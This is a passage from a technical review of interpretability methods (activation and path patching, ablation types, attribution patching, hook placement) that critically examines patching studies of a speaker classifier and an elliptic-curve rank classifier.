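An experimenter can patch the whole residual stream at one position, the output of a head or MLP layer, or a single neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units before moving to smaller ones. Patching large units has larger effects but is less informative. In the toy classifier, patching either the head's output or the neuron recovers the full gap, because all the information from the three positions passes through each of them. In any classifier with a CLS readout, patching the final CLS vector gives a recovery of exactly 1, whatever the network has learned. High recovery shows that the relevant difference passes through the patched location, but the network may have computed it elsewhere.

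The same caution applies to patching several layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of patching a window of three, five or ten neighbouring MLP layers was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching those layers one at a time. The result of patching a window therefore applies to the window as a whole, not to its individual layers.

Izadi and colleagues found that in image classifiers, patching a single region often transferred too little information to the blank image, because features spread to neighbouring positions. They therefore patch the immediate neighbours too, from the first layer to about two thirds of the way through the network. In later layers, each position holds a lot of information from the rest of the image, so a patch there no longer tests a single region.

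### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects every later component. Path patching limits it to one route. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a first-layer head A influences the answer through a second-layer head B. The noising version has four steps:

1. Run the model on both inputs and save all component outputs.
2. Assemble the input that B receives in the clean run, but with A's corrupted output in place of its clean one. Keep everything else, including the output of the first MLP layer, at its clean value.
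3. Compute B's output from this mixed input.
4. Run the model on the clean input with this output in place of B's normal one, and let the components after B recompute.

The direct effect is the special case where the receiver is the final readout. The toy classifier's head has two routes to the answer. Patching the direct route through the residual stream changes nothing because the readout weight is zero, while patching the route through the neuron closes the whole gap.

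Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching cannot distinguish between two cases. In the first, a component affects the output only through a later component. In the second, it affects the output directly, while a later component amplifies or dampens its signal. Path patching can distinguish them because the component has a direct route to the output only in the second case.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes by giving each its own copy of the input. A network with two layers f₀ and f₁ and a residual stream computes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. With numbered copies this becomes

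f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Replacing only x₃ with the corrupted input tests the route through both layers and leaves the other three alone.

They used this to test a well-known explanation of induction heads, which help a language model continue repeated text. Their model had two attention layers and no MLP layers. They kept the routes that the explanation named and fed unrelated text into the induction heads' other routes. The explanation scored 28.2%, where 0% means doing no better than assuming the induction heads are irrelevant and 100% means matching the model's loss on every example. Adding more routes through the first layer raised the score to 48.6%. The explanation was partly right, but ordinary patching of the heads would not have shown how much it left out.

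The difference between components and routes also affects published scores. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, subsets of a model's components and connections that reproduce a behaviour. Keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, as most studies do, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Repeated searches also returned different sets of connections that worked equally well, so finding one working set doesn't show that it is the only one.

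### Kinds of ablation

Unlike patching, ablation needs no chosen partner input. The main kinds differ in the value that replaces the component's own:

- Zero ablation uses zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation uses its value on a randomly drawn input.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for most components, since nothing in training makes it neutral. A mean can also be a poor choice, because a mean taken over inputs of only one class gives later components information about that class.

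In the toy classifier, the result can depend heavily on the replacement. The entries below give the share of the gap destroyed in the clean run. The mean is taken over the clean and corrupted inputs.

| Position (weight) | Noising | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.6) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (0.3) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 (0.1) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Zero ablation reverses the ranking, but both rankings are correct because the two methods measure different things. Position 1 contributes a constant 0.6 to the head's output on both inputs, and without it the neuron never fires. The classifier needs this constant but cannot use it to tell the two inputs apart.

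Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model: it deletes information about the input, and it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. They proposed optimal ablation to keep spoofing small. For the median head or MLP layer of GPT-2 small, on the task with John and Mary, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, spoofing caused most of the damage from the older methods.

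Results for whole circuits can depend just as strongly on the replacement values. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) built circuits by setting each connection outside them to its value from a corrupted prompt. With mean values instead, two circuits for completing Python documentation fell to zero accuracy, while a third circuit for the same task, in another model, kept an accuracy of 0.92.

### Hook placement, controls and held-out tests

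A patch can also fail because of a programming mistake. Researchers usually intervene with a hook, a piece of code that reads or overwrites a value during a run. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, October 2026) examines a mistake that Huang found in existing code. GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side in a vector and multiplies it by an output matrix. Each head has its own slice of the vector before this multiplication, but afterwards every entry can contain contributions from all heads. The faulty hook set a head-sized slice to zero after the multiplication, so it removed part of every head's output instead of one head's whole output.

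Huang compared the two placements for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, on a task where the model had to continue a repeated sequence of four words. The correlation between the faulty and correct effects was 0.057, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001.

The faulty code runs without errors and produces a plausible ranking, so only a test can expose it. Huang's tests check that the hook changes exactly one head's slice before the multiplication, and that the model's original output returns after the hook is removed. Patching allows two more simple checks. Copying a clean value into the clean run must change nothing, and copying the full set of final vectors must recover the whole gap.

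Huang also shows that accuracy can miss a head's effect. GPT-2 small got 0% of a set of addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy further. On the copying task it scored 99.5%, and a head could reduce the model's confidence considerably without changing an answer. The log-probability of the correct answer still varied on both tasks, and Huang used it to select heads.

Huang's study selected heads using half of the 200 copying examples and tested them on the other half. Splitting the examples matters whenever an experimenter picks the largest of many effects. For example, the highest of the 600 possible scores on one pair of recordings in Kalnāre and colleagues' speaker classifier will probably overstate that component's effect on other pairs. In Huang's study, the ranking was very similar on the two halves, with a correlation of 0.974. Removing the five selected heads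 one at a time lowered the log-probability on the held-out half by an average of 0.412. The average was 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the selected five.

The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is weaker. Their effect was larger on copying than on addition, but 7.8% of random draws would show a difference at least as large. In a rerun with 500 examples per task, the figure rose to 27.4%. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage could plausibly affect many tasks. The heads selected in DistilGPT2 did pass the specificity test. Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that the unnatural zeros may cause some of the effects.

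Other recent studies add controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches heads before the output matrix and repeats each patch with values from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different symbols. If the effect survives, the heads must carry something other than the particular symbols. The study also patches the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses one part of the data to choose the best place to patch and the rest to test that choice, and repeats this for 200 random splits.

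In a small classifier, patching from another input of the *same* class is a more useful control than patching random heads. A network with eight heads has only 28 pairs of heads, so the experimenter can test all of them instead of sampling. If a same-class patch moves Δ as much as a patch from the other class does, the component carries differences between individual inputs, not specifically between the classes.

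### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every pair of inputs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If a patch changes a component's value from a to a + δ, the estimated change in the output is

estimate = ∇Δ(a) · δ,

the slope of the logit difference at the original value times the size of the change. One backward pass gives the slopes for all components.

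The estimate is exact only if the rest of the network responds linearly. In the toy classifier's corrupted run, the neuron is off and every slope is zero, so the estimated recoveries are 0, 0 and 0, whereas exact denoising gives 0, 0 and 0.5. In the clean run, the neuron is on and the slopes for the three values are 6, 3 and 1. Noising changes the values by 0, −1 and −10, so the estimated shares destroyed are 0, 0.5 and 1.67. The true shares are 0, 0.5 and 1, because the neuron switches off partway through the last change.

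Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the main error to this kind of response in the later network, not to the patched component. They write the error as ½ δᵀHδ plus a smaller remainder, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's value. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, the error for the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects.

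Computing the curvature term takes one additional backward pass, and adding it to the estimate usually makes the estimate more accurate. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, it reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the change into five steps reduced it to 3%. In one other model, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. The size of the curvature term relative to the estimate can also be used to flag unreliable estimates. In the model used to test this, the recommended threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of its flags were false alarms.

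The theory assumes smooth neurons. A neuron of the form max(0, x), as in Konda's network and the toy classifier, has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. In the toy classifier, the correction would therefore be zero in both runs and would fix neither of the errors above. In the clean run, the warning score for position 3 would also be zero, so the overestimate there would go unnoticed. In the corrupted run, every estimate is zero, and Zhang and Wang's procedure flags all zero estimates. It would therefore catch the error at position 3 but also flag positions 1 and 2, where the estimates are right.

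Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead measure a few components exactly and use the errors in those components' estimates to adjust the other estimates. This lowered the error by up to 26% on single prompts and by 75% to 79% for effects averaged over many prompts about facts.

Gradient approximations are rarely necessary for a small classifier, because an experimenter can run its few hundred position or head patches exactly. Single neurons are the exception, because patching every neuron at every position where it can affect the answer would take 66,560 runs per pair in Konda's network: 512 neurons at each of 129 positions in the first layer, and 512 at the CLS position in the second. An experimenter could use gradients to shorten that list, as long as they then run exact patches on the remaining neurons and on a random sample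 of those ruled out.

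## Two trained classifiers tested: spoken vowels and elliptic curves

The studies of the speaker classifier and the rank classifier both compare patching effects with attention patterns. Kalnāre and colleagues patched between single pairs of recordings, while Konda averaged over 200 pairs of curves. Both studies number layers and heads from zero.

### Patching between recordings of one speaker

Kalnāre and colleagues trained their three-layer network, which has eight attention heads per layer, on 270 recordings, 30 from each of the nine speakers. It correctly identified the speaker in 97.57% of 370 test recordings, with nine errors.

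In each pair, the corrupted input is one of these misclassified recordings, and the clean input is another recording of the same speaker that the network classified correctly with a confidence above 95%. The inputs in the pairs described so far had different correct answers, but these have the same one, so a patch tests what the misclassified recording lacked, and only indirectly what distinguishes one speaker from another.

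In the main pair, the network gave speaker 2 a probability of 1.00 on the clean recording and 0.107 on the corrupted one, which it classified as speaker 3. The score for a patch is the change in the probability of speaker 2, which could rise by at most 0.893. Copying the outputs of all eight heads in layer 0 from the clean run raised it by 0.89. The architecture doesn't guarantee this result, because the corrupted recording's embedding stayed in the residual stream. The same patch in layers 1 and 2 had smaller effects.

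Kalnāre and colleagues then patched one head at a time. They report that, on this recording, each of five heads in layer 0 raised the probability above 0.78 by itself. Head 6 raised it most, by 0.68, to 0.787, which was less than one percentage point higher than any of the other four. The five gains add up to more than 3.3, but the probability could rise by only 0.89, so the gains cannot be additive.

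Single positions of head 6 had much smaller effects. About half of the 25 time steps changed the probability by less than 0.01, two lowered it slightly, and only steps 1, 16, 21 and 23 raised it by more than 0.05. The 25 changes sum to 0.43, compared with 0.68 for the whole head. Kalnāre and colleagues attribute the difference to nonlinear interactions between positions.

Interactions are likely in a transformer, but these two numbers don't establish them, because effects that add in log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), don't add in probability. The full head patch raised speaker 2's log-odds by 3.43, from −2.12 to +1.31. If each of the 25 positions contributed an equal share of 0.137 and the shares simply added up, each patch alone would raise the probability by only 0.014, and the 25 changes would sum to 0.35. A shortfall like the one in the study can therefore arise without any interaction.

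Combining patches gives better evidence. The best single patch, head 7 of layer 0 at step 21, raised the probability by 0.127. The five best patches together brought it to 0.540, enough for a correct answer. Adding the sixth lowered it to 0.478, even though that patch produced the sixth-largest gain when applied alone. Ten patches raised it to 0.745.

With nine classes, the drop does not quite prove that the patches interact. It would if there were only two, because probability would then always rise with the logit difference. Here, the sixth patch might lower the score of speaker 3, the main rival at the start, while raising the score of another speaker who had become the main rival after five patches. Logit differences against each rival would distinguish this explanation from an interaction between patches.

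### Time steps that a head reads and time steps where it writes

The study also averaged head 6's attention weights over all query positions to show how much attention each time step receives. The attention was concentrated on a few steps, notably some of the last ones. Two of the four strongest position patches were also late, at steps 21 and 23.

This overlap is hard to interpret because attention weights describe which time steps a head takes information from, while the position patch changes the head's output. The patch replaces what the head adds to the stream at one step, and that output is already an average over all 25 steps. Kalnāre and colleagues draw each patch as an arrow from an input time step to a head and then to the class. The experiment supports the link from the head to the class, but it didn't test whether the information came from that time step.

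Kalnare's (2025) thesis on the same classifier, *Adaptation of Mechanistic Interpretability Methods to Time Series Transformers in Classification Tasks*, describes recordings of 7 to 29 frames, cut or padded to 25. The last steps of a short recording contain only padding, so a patch there could transfer a difference in length rather than in voice.

### What two pairs can show

On the second pair, the network had mistaken speaker 3 for speaker 8. Patching all heads in a layer again had the largest effect at layer 0, where it raised the correct speaker's probability from 0.185 to 0.855. This time head 3 had the largest effect of any single head, but it raised the probability by only 0.19. Heads 1 and 7 came next.

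In another pair from the thesis, the network had assigned a different recording of speaker 2 to speaker 9. Kalnare examined head 3 there too. Two position patches were enough for a correct answer, compared with five in the main pair, and the probability rose with every added patch, reaching 0.965 after ten. The two errors on the same speaker thus led to different heads and different patterns of combination.

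A single pair is enough to show that certain head outputs can change the answer on one recording. The second pair is a counterexample to the claim that head 6 is the network's main carrier of speaker identity. Neither pair can show how often a head matters or what role it has for a speaker. The agreement on layer 0 is suggestive, but it rests on two errors that the researchers selected. Misclassified recordings are also unusual inputs for this network, so the results are more direct evidence of how to repair its failures than of how it normally classifies correctly.

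A complete test would be practical. No speaker has more than 88 test recordings, so pairing each of the nine errors with every suitable recording of the same speaker gives fewer than 800 pairs. At 600 patches per pair, that is under half a million runs of a very small network.

The study also lacks negative controls such as those in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*. A useful control would copy the head outputs from a recording of a third speaker. If the network then predicted the third speaker, the heads would be transferring speaker identity; if it predicted speaker 2 again, the patch would merely be disrupting whatever caused the error.

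### Elliptic curves and their traces

Konda's network has a more abstract task, but its inputs have a known mathematical structure, which makes the patching results easier to check.

The trace of an elliptic curve at a prime p is a(p) = p + 1 − N, where N is the number of solutions to the curve's equation modulo p, including one "point at infinity". On average, N is p + 1. The trace lies between −2√p and 2√p, and at a few "bad" primes for each curve it is −1, 0 or 1. Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions modulo p and therefore lower traces.

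Fixed rules extend the definition to composite numbers. If m and n have no common factor, then a(mn) = a(m)a(n), and for all but the bad primes, a(p²) = a(p)² − p. The network receives a(n)/(2√n) for n from 1 to 128. The values at the 31 primes in that range contain nearly all the information, and the values at composite positions combine them.

Mathematicians have long estimated rank with the Mestre–Nagao sum,

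S = (1/log B) × Σ a(p) (log p)/p,

which runs over the primes below a bound B and omits the bad ones. As B grows, S should approach ½ minus the rank, so ½ for rank 0 and −½ for rank 1. Each prime in effect casts a vote with weight (log p)/p. Konda gives the sum an AUC of about 0.95 as a predictor of rank.

### Fifty networks trained on the same curves

The data contain 62,298 curves with a conductor of at most 10,000. The conductor is a number whose prime factors are exactly the curve's bad primes, and it measures how complicated the curve is. Konda trained all 50 copies of the network on the same 80% of the curves. On average, the copies correctly classified 98.7% of the remaining rank-0 curves and 99.5% of the remaining rank-1 curves.

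Many test curves have a related curve with identical traces in the training data, so Konda divided the test set to check whether the networks could have memorized answers. A representative network was 99.7% accurate on the 60% of test curves with an exact duplicate. It was still 98.9% accurate on the 16% with neither a duplicate nor a match for a quadratic twist (a related curve whose traces differ only in sign), so memorization can explain little of that accuracy.

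On average, the 50 networks gave the same answer on 99.2% of test curves. Konda ran the detailed experiments, including the patching and the neuron analysis, on the network with the most typical predictions.

Attention from the CLS position favoured primes in all 50 networks. Of the 200 heads in layer 0, 198 gave more weight to prime positions than to composite ones. The ratio of prime to composite weight, averaged over each network's four heads, ranged from 2.1 to 50. Favouring primes is sensible because they determine the rest of the data, but this preference doesn't show which primes affect the answer.

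### Small direct contributions from the heads

Logit attribution across the 50 networks gave the largest share to the layer-1 MLP, the last component before the readout. The average size of its contribution was 3.2 times that of the layer-0 MLP and 7.5 times that of a single attention head.

The MLP's contribution is 7.5 times the average head's, but the network has eight heads, so their combined contribution would slightly exceed the MLP's if they all had the same sign. The heads' combined share of the variance, less than 15%, is therefore better evidence that they directly do little to distinguish one curve from another.

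Attention is still important in this network despite its low attribution, because information about a curve can reach CLS only through attention heads. Replacing every head's output at the CLS position with its average would make the logit difference identical for all curves. The network would then give the same answer for every curve and be right about half the time.

The attribution results show where the network assembles the score. Most of the variation enters through the last MLP, which processes information that the attention heads have moved to CLS. Konda uses this result as a reason to examine that layer's neurons.

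### Patch effects compared with attention

In the patching experiment, Konda used a rank-0 curve as the clean input and a rank-1 curve as the corrupted one, copied the residual stream at one position, and averaged the recovery score over 200 pairs. The table lists the ten positions with the largest effects in layer 0, plus position 11. The attention column gives the weight from CLS in head 3 of layer 0, and the last column gives the Mestre–Nagao weight for comparison.

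| Position | Patch effect | Attention, head 3 | (log p)/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 | 0.20 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 | 0.28 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 17 | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.17 |
| 9 = 3² | 0.016 | negligible | – |
| 26 = 2 × 13 | 0.015 | negligible | – |
| 25 = 5² | 0.015 | negligible | – |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.32 |
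| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 | 0.22 |

Position 31 has the largest effect but receives little attention, while position 11 receives the most attention but is not among the ten positions with the largest effects. Konda concludes that attention identifies the right kind of position, the primes, but not the most important ones.

The contrast in attention between positions 11 and 31 is less sharp than it looks. If the head spread its attention evenly over all 129 positions, each would receive 0.0078, so a weight "below 0.01" could be average, though Konda describes the attention at position 31 as near zero. Position 11 does receive about 13 times the even share.

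The attention column also covers only one of the four heads in layer 0 and none in layer 1, while a patch can act through every later head that attends to the position. Other heads might give position 31 more weight, or its value might reach CLS through another position. A fair comparison would at least include the attention of all eight heads. Even then, attention weights do not show what information a head moves from each position, which is one general reason for such mismatches.

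### Before or after the layer

In layer 1, Konda found that only the patch at the CLS position had an effect, which the paper calls a perfect spike. The paper doesn't specify exactly where the patch took place, and the location determines whether this is a discovery.

If Konda patched the stream after layer 1, the architecture guarantees that patching the final CLS vector recovers exactly 1 and patching any other final vector recovers 0. If the patch came before the attention step of layer 1, the other positions could still have reached CLS through that layer's heads. The spike would then mean that those positions no longer supplied anything relevant to the answer, which would be a finding about the trained network.

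The position of the patch also changes what the table means. A patch before layer 0 replaces the embedded input, so the heads of layer 0 can read the new value. A patch after layer 0 comes when those heads have already read the old value, so it can reach CLS only through the heads of layer 1. The attention column then describes a head upstream of the patch, which could not have transmitted the patch's effect.

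Anyone with the code could determine whether the patch is applied before or after layer 0 with two extra runs per pair. If it is applied before, patching CLS alone must have no effect, because the CLS vector is the same for both curves, and patching the other 128 positions together must give a recovery of exactly 1. Neither result holds in general if the patch is applied after the layer.

The ten largest effects in the table add up to only 0.20. Such small effects would fit a patch after layer 0, when much of the information may already have moved to CLS, but the direction of the experiment could also explain them. Konda found that most of the neurons that best separate the classes are active on rank-0 curves and silent on rank-1 curves. The patches put single clean values into runs on rank-1 curves, where one value may often not be enough to lift a silent neuron over its threshold, as at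 position 2 of the toy classifier. Konda reports only denoising, so the ranking might differ in the other direction.

### Can 200 pairs rank these positions?

Konda gives no error bars for the patch effects. The leading two positions differ by 0.003, so the uncertainty matters.

There is good reason to expect it to be large. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, plotted traces for curves of rank 0 and rank 1 with conductors up to 3,000. The average traces of the two classes differed clearly, most of all at small primes, but the traces of any single curve looked like noise.

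The Mestre–Nagao sum differs by about 1 between the two ranks. It is roughly a weighted average of the traces, so a(31) should also differ by about 1 on average, which is 1/(2√31), or 0.09, in the units of the network's input. Two randomly chosen curves typically differ by about 0.7 at that position, so the irrelevant variation in a single patching pair is about eight times the average difference between ranks.

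If the effect of a patch is proportional to the change in the trace, an average effect of 0.034 has a standard deviation of about 0.27 across pairs, which gives a standard error of about 0.019 over 200 pairs. Even if the class averages were twice as far apart as assumed, the standard error would be nearly 0.01, three times the lead of position 31 over position 13. The difference between positions 31 and 11 might also be due to chance.

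This estimate treats the network as linear, which it isn't, so it can't replace the actual spread over the 200 pairs. An experimenter could calculate that spread from the existing results and reduce the error by adding pairs, since the more than 12,000 test curves give millions of possible pairs. Same-class patches, here between two curves of equal rank, would provide a baseline.

The Mestre–Nagao weights are another reason to be cautious about the ranking. If the network computes something close to this sum and the class difference in a(p) is similar at each prime, position 11 should have about twice the effect of position 31. Positions 2 and 3 should have even larger effects, but neither is in the top ten. Either the ranking is too noisy, the patches measured something other than the influence of each prime's trace, or the sum does not fully describe what the network does.

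### One trace, four positions

The second possibility arises because every real curve satisfies a(62) = a(2)a(31), a(93) = a(3)a(31) and a(124) = a(4)a(31), so positions 62, 93 and 124 also carry information about a(31). Replacing the value at position 31 alone breaks each of these relations, unless the other factor is zero or the two curves have the same a(31).

The patched input then contains two inconsistent versions of the trace, and the network can use either. The score at position 31 measures the effect of changing one copy while the others keep their old values. Smaller primes have more copies (13 has eight other multiples up to 128, and 11 has ten), so single-position patches could understate the effects of small primes more than those of large ones. This might contribute to the low score of position 11. The effect at position 26 also can't be traced to a single source, because that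 position combines a(2) and a(13).

The practical effect of this is uncertain, because the heads put little attention weight on composite positions. An experiment could measure it by changing a(31) in the input, recalculating the other three values, and comparing the result with that of changing a(31) alone.

Another solution is to train on primes only, so that no input value is a product of others. Howard and colleagues describe a one-layer transformer that receives only the first 100 primes and classifies 99.51% of test curves correctly. The composite inputs in Konda's experiment are therefore probably unnecessary for high accuracy.

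### Twenty neurons and a probe

Konda ranked the 512 neurons of the layer-1 MLP at the CLS position in two ways. The first ranking used how well a neuron separates the classes, measured as the difference between its average activations on rank-0 and rank-1 curves, divided by the within-class spread. The second used the size of the neuron's readout weight.

A logistic regression on the 20 neurons with the best separation predicted rank with an AUC of 0.992. Konda calls these 20 neurons a sparse circuit. Summing the contributions of the five neurons with the largest readout weights gave an AUC of at most 0.507, which is chance. Including neuron 199 raised it to 0.883, and with 20 neurons it was 0.956. None of the ten neurons with the largest readout weights was among the 100 with the best separation.

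Konda interprets this as a flaw in the readout, which supposedly extracts less from the circuit than it could, but the evidence is weak. A neuron's contribution depends on its activation as well as its readout weight, so a neuron that stays silent or is equally active on both classes can have a large weight without separating them. According to the paper's abstract, both 0.992 and 0.956 come from the same neurons, but the procedure in the main text selects 20 neurons by separation for the first figure and 20 by readout weight for the second. The comparison therefore changes the neurons as well as the weights. The complete network has an AUC of at least 0.999, so a bad readout is unlikely.

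Most of the jump to 0.883 must come from neuron 199, because the five neurons before it contributed almost no class information. Yet at least 100 neurons separate the classes better than neuron 199 by Konda's measure. The class information is probably spread over many neurons, and another set of 20 might have worked nearly as well in the regression.

Like any probe, the regression shows that these 20 activations contain enough information to predict rank, but it doesn't show that the network relies on them. Attribution with the network's own weights is stronger evidence that it does. The 20 neurons together contributed +9.71 to Δ on rank-0 curves and +1.19 on rank-1 curves, a difference of about 8.5. For neurons in the last MLP layer, this attribution is close to a causal measurement. Konda doesn't report the average Δ for each class, so it is unclear how much of the network's total separation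 comes from the circuit.

Of the 20 neurons, 17 fire more on rank-0 curves and three fire more on rank-1 curves. Those three have positive readout weights, so they push weakly towards rank 0 when they fire. Three of the other 17 push towards rank 1. On average, the circuit as a whole pushes towards rank 0 on both kinds of curve, but much less on rank-1 curves. Something outside the circuit, such as other neurons or a constant term, must therefore make Δ negative on rank-1 curves.

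Neuron 405, one of the three rank-1 neurons, is the only neuron ablated in the study. Removing it lowered Δ by an average of 0.026 on the curves where it fires. This confirms the sign of its readout weight, but the change is tiny compared with the class difference of 8.5.

An experimenter could test the circuit as a whole by replacing the other 492 neurons with their averages and checking whether the network still classifies correctly. A second test would replace the circuit's 20 neurons and keep the rest. Both tests need a comparison with other sets of 20 neurons, including sets chosen from the next-best hundred, because the class signal seems to be widely spread.

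### How closely the neurons match the formula

Konda claims that the network learned the Mestre–Nagao sum from data, and tested this by fitting each circuit neuron's input, before the threshold, as a weighted sum of the prime traces. These fits explained 81% to 89% of the variance. For neuron 99, the best separator, the fitted weights had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the Mestre–Nagao weights and an ordinary correlation of 0.952.

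The rank correlation is less specific than it seems because it compares only the order of the weights. The Mestre–Nagao weights decrease from each prime to the next, except that 3 has a slightly larger weight than 2. Any set of weights that decreases with each successive prime would therefore have a rank correlation above 0.999 with them over the 31 primes.

The ordinary correlation depends on the shape of the decline, but it doesn't single out the formula (log p)/p either. Over the same primes, weights of 1/√p correlate with the formula at 0.97, better than the neuron's own weights do, and weights of 1/p correlate with it at 0.88. The results show that neuron 99 gives more weight to the traces of small primes and that its weights decline roughly as the Mestre–Nagao formula does. To show that the logarithm belongs in the description, Konda would have to show that the formula fits better than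 close alternatives.

Two other neurons among the top five rank-0 detectors, 412 and 396, also had rank correlations of at least 0.997. The remaining two, 506 and 335, had correlations of only 0.59 and 0.65, and neuron 335 is one of the neurons that push towards rank 1.

Independent work makes such a decline more plausible. Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations, Mestre–Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves*, trained convolutional networks on prime traces and measured how sensitive the class scores were to each trace. Early in training, the sensitivities followed the difference between the class averages, an oscillating pattern called murmurations. For conductors up to 10,000, they later resembled the Mestre–Nagao weights, with more emphasis on small primes.

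These sensitivities are slopes, so they describe small changes around one input. Bieri and colleagues checked how well the slopes accounted for the whole score. The slopes predicted it closely in the first few rounds of training, but later the median error was about 30% to 100% of the change they were meant to explain. So even a network whose average sensitivities look like the Mestre–Nagao weights does not necessarily compute a simple weighted sum.

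Konda's network must also do more than compute this one sum. Konda describes the circuit as containing parallel, approximately scaled copies of the sum. Exact copies, even with different thresholds, would add no information and could hardly improve on the sum's AUC of 0.95, but the 20 neurons reach 0.992 and the whole network at least 0.999. The improvement has to come from how the neurons depart from the formula, through their different emphasis on particular primes and the 11% to 19% of their input that no weighted sum of prime traces explains.

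## Why attention patterns and causal effects come apart

In Konda's elliptic-curve network, the position that received the most attention in one head was not among those with the largest patch effects. Sampling noise and the choice of head could explain some of that mismatch, but attention and patch effects can differ even when both are measured perfectly. An attention weight is only one factor in what a head adds to the residual stream, and a patch effect also depends on how later components respond.

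### What an attention weight leaves out

Suppose a patch replaces the value vector vⱼ at position j with v′ⱼ while the attention pattern stays the same. The head's weighted average at the CLS position then changes by

Aⱼ (v′ⱼ − vⱼ),

where Aⱼ is the weight on position j. In the toy classifier, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the values on the clean and corrupted inputs differ by 0, 1 and 10. The products are 0, 0.3 and 1, so the ranking by effect is the reverse of the ranking by attention. Position 1, whose value is the same on both inputs, would have no patch effect even with a weight of 0.99.

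In a trained network the values are vectors, so their direction matters as well as their size. Suppose later components use only the first entry of a head's output. Changing the value at a position with weight 0.5 by (0, 4) then has no effect, while changing the value at a position with weight 0.1 by (3, 0) moves that entry by 0.3. The attention pattern doesn't show either change, because separate matrices produce the weights and the values.

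High attention can also fall on a position with a very short value vector. Softmax weights always sum to one, so a head must distribute its full attention weight even on inputs where it has little to add.

### Information that takes two steps

Attention weights from CLS also don't show where information originated if it arrived through another position. Suppose position 13 attends to position 31 with a weight of 0.5 in the first layer, and CLS attends to position 13 with a weight of 0.4 in the second. Information from position 31 then reaches CLS with a combined weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, even if CLS never attends to position 31.

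The second layer's attention pattern would show CLS attending to position 13, but not whether the information CLS received came from that position's own input or from other positions.

### Averages over inputs and heads

Researchers usually report attention as an average over many inputs, which can hide how a head's attention varies between them. A head that gives a position a weight of 0.9 on one input in ten and 0.01 on the rest averages 0.099. A head that gives the position 0.1 on every input has almost the same average, although only the first head could decide the class on some inputs and ignore the position on the others.

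Averaging attention weights over heads hides the sign of each head's contribution. If two heads attend strongly to the same position, but one pushes towards the first class and the other equally towards the second, the average weight is high and the net direct effect is zero. Averaging patch effects over pairs can also mislead. If patching a position raises the logit difference by 2 in half the pairs and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average effect is zero, so the spread across pairs is as important as the mean.

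### When a patch changes the pattern

Patching the residual stream at a position changes both the key and the value that later heads compute there, so their attention to that position can change. If it does, their attention to every other position changes too, because the weights sum to one.

If the score of position j before the softmax rises slightly, the head's weighted average r changes at the rate

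Aⱼ (vⱼ − r).

The head's output, r, is an average of the values weighted by attention, so more attention to a position pulls r towards that position's value. On the toy classifier's clean input, r is 1.6 and position 1 has a value of 1, so more attention to position 1 would lower r. An attention map from the unpatched run doesn't show this effect because it contains only the weights from before the patch.

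### Copies and attention self-repair

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes attention self-repair, in which blocking a heavily attended position doesn't change the head's output. In the paper's example, a head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values there are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If an experimenter blocks the first position by removing its score before the softmax, its weight moves to the second position, where the value is also 1, so the output doesn't change. Blocking only the second position has no effect either. Blocking both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

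The rate formula gives the same result, since vⱼ and r are both 1 at the two attended positions. Edin and colleagues prove more generally that if all positions with substantial weight affect the output equally per unit of weight, the gradient with respect to any one of their scores is close to zero. Attribution patching relies on gradients, so it can underestimate the effects of the components that set those scores. To correct this, they flatten the softmax while computing gradients, which approximates the effect of blocking several positions together. They report self-repair on all inputs and in all the language models they tested.

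Self-repair hides a position's effect when attention to it is blocked, but not when its value is patched. Suppose a head attends to two positions with weights of 0.5, and both values are 1. Changing the first value to 0 while keeping the weights fixed lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. Blocking and value patching can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same position matters to the same head.

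### The debate over text classifiers

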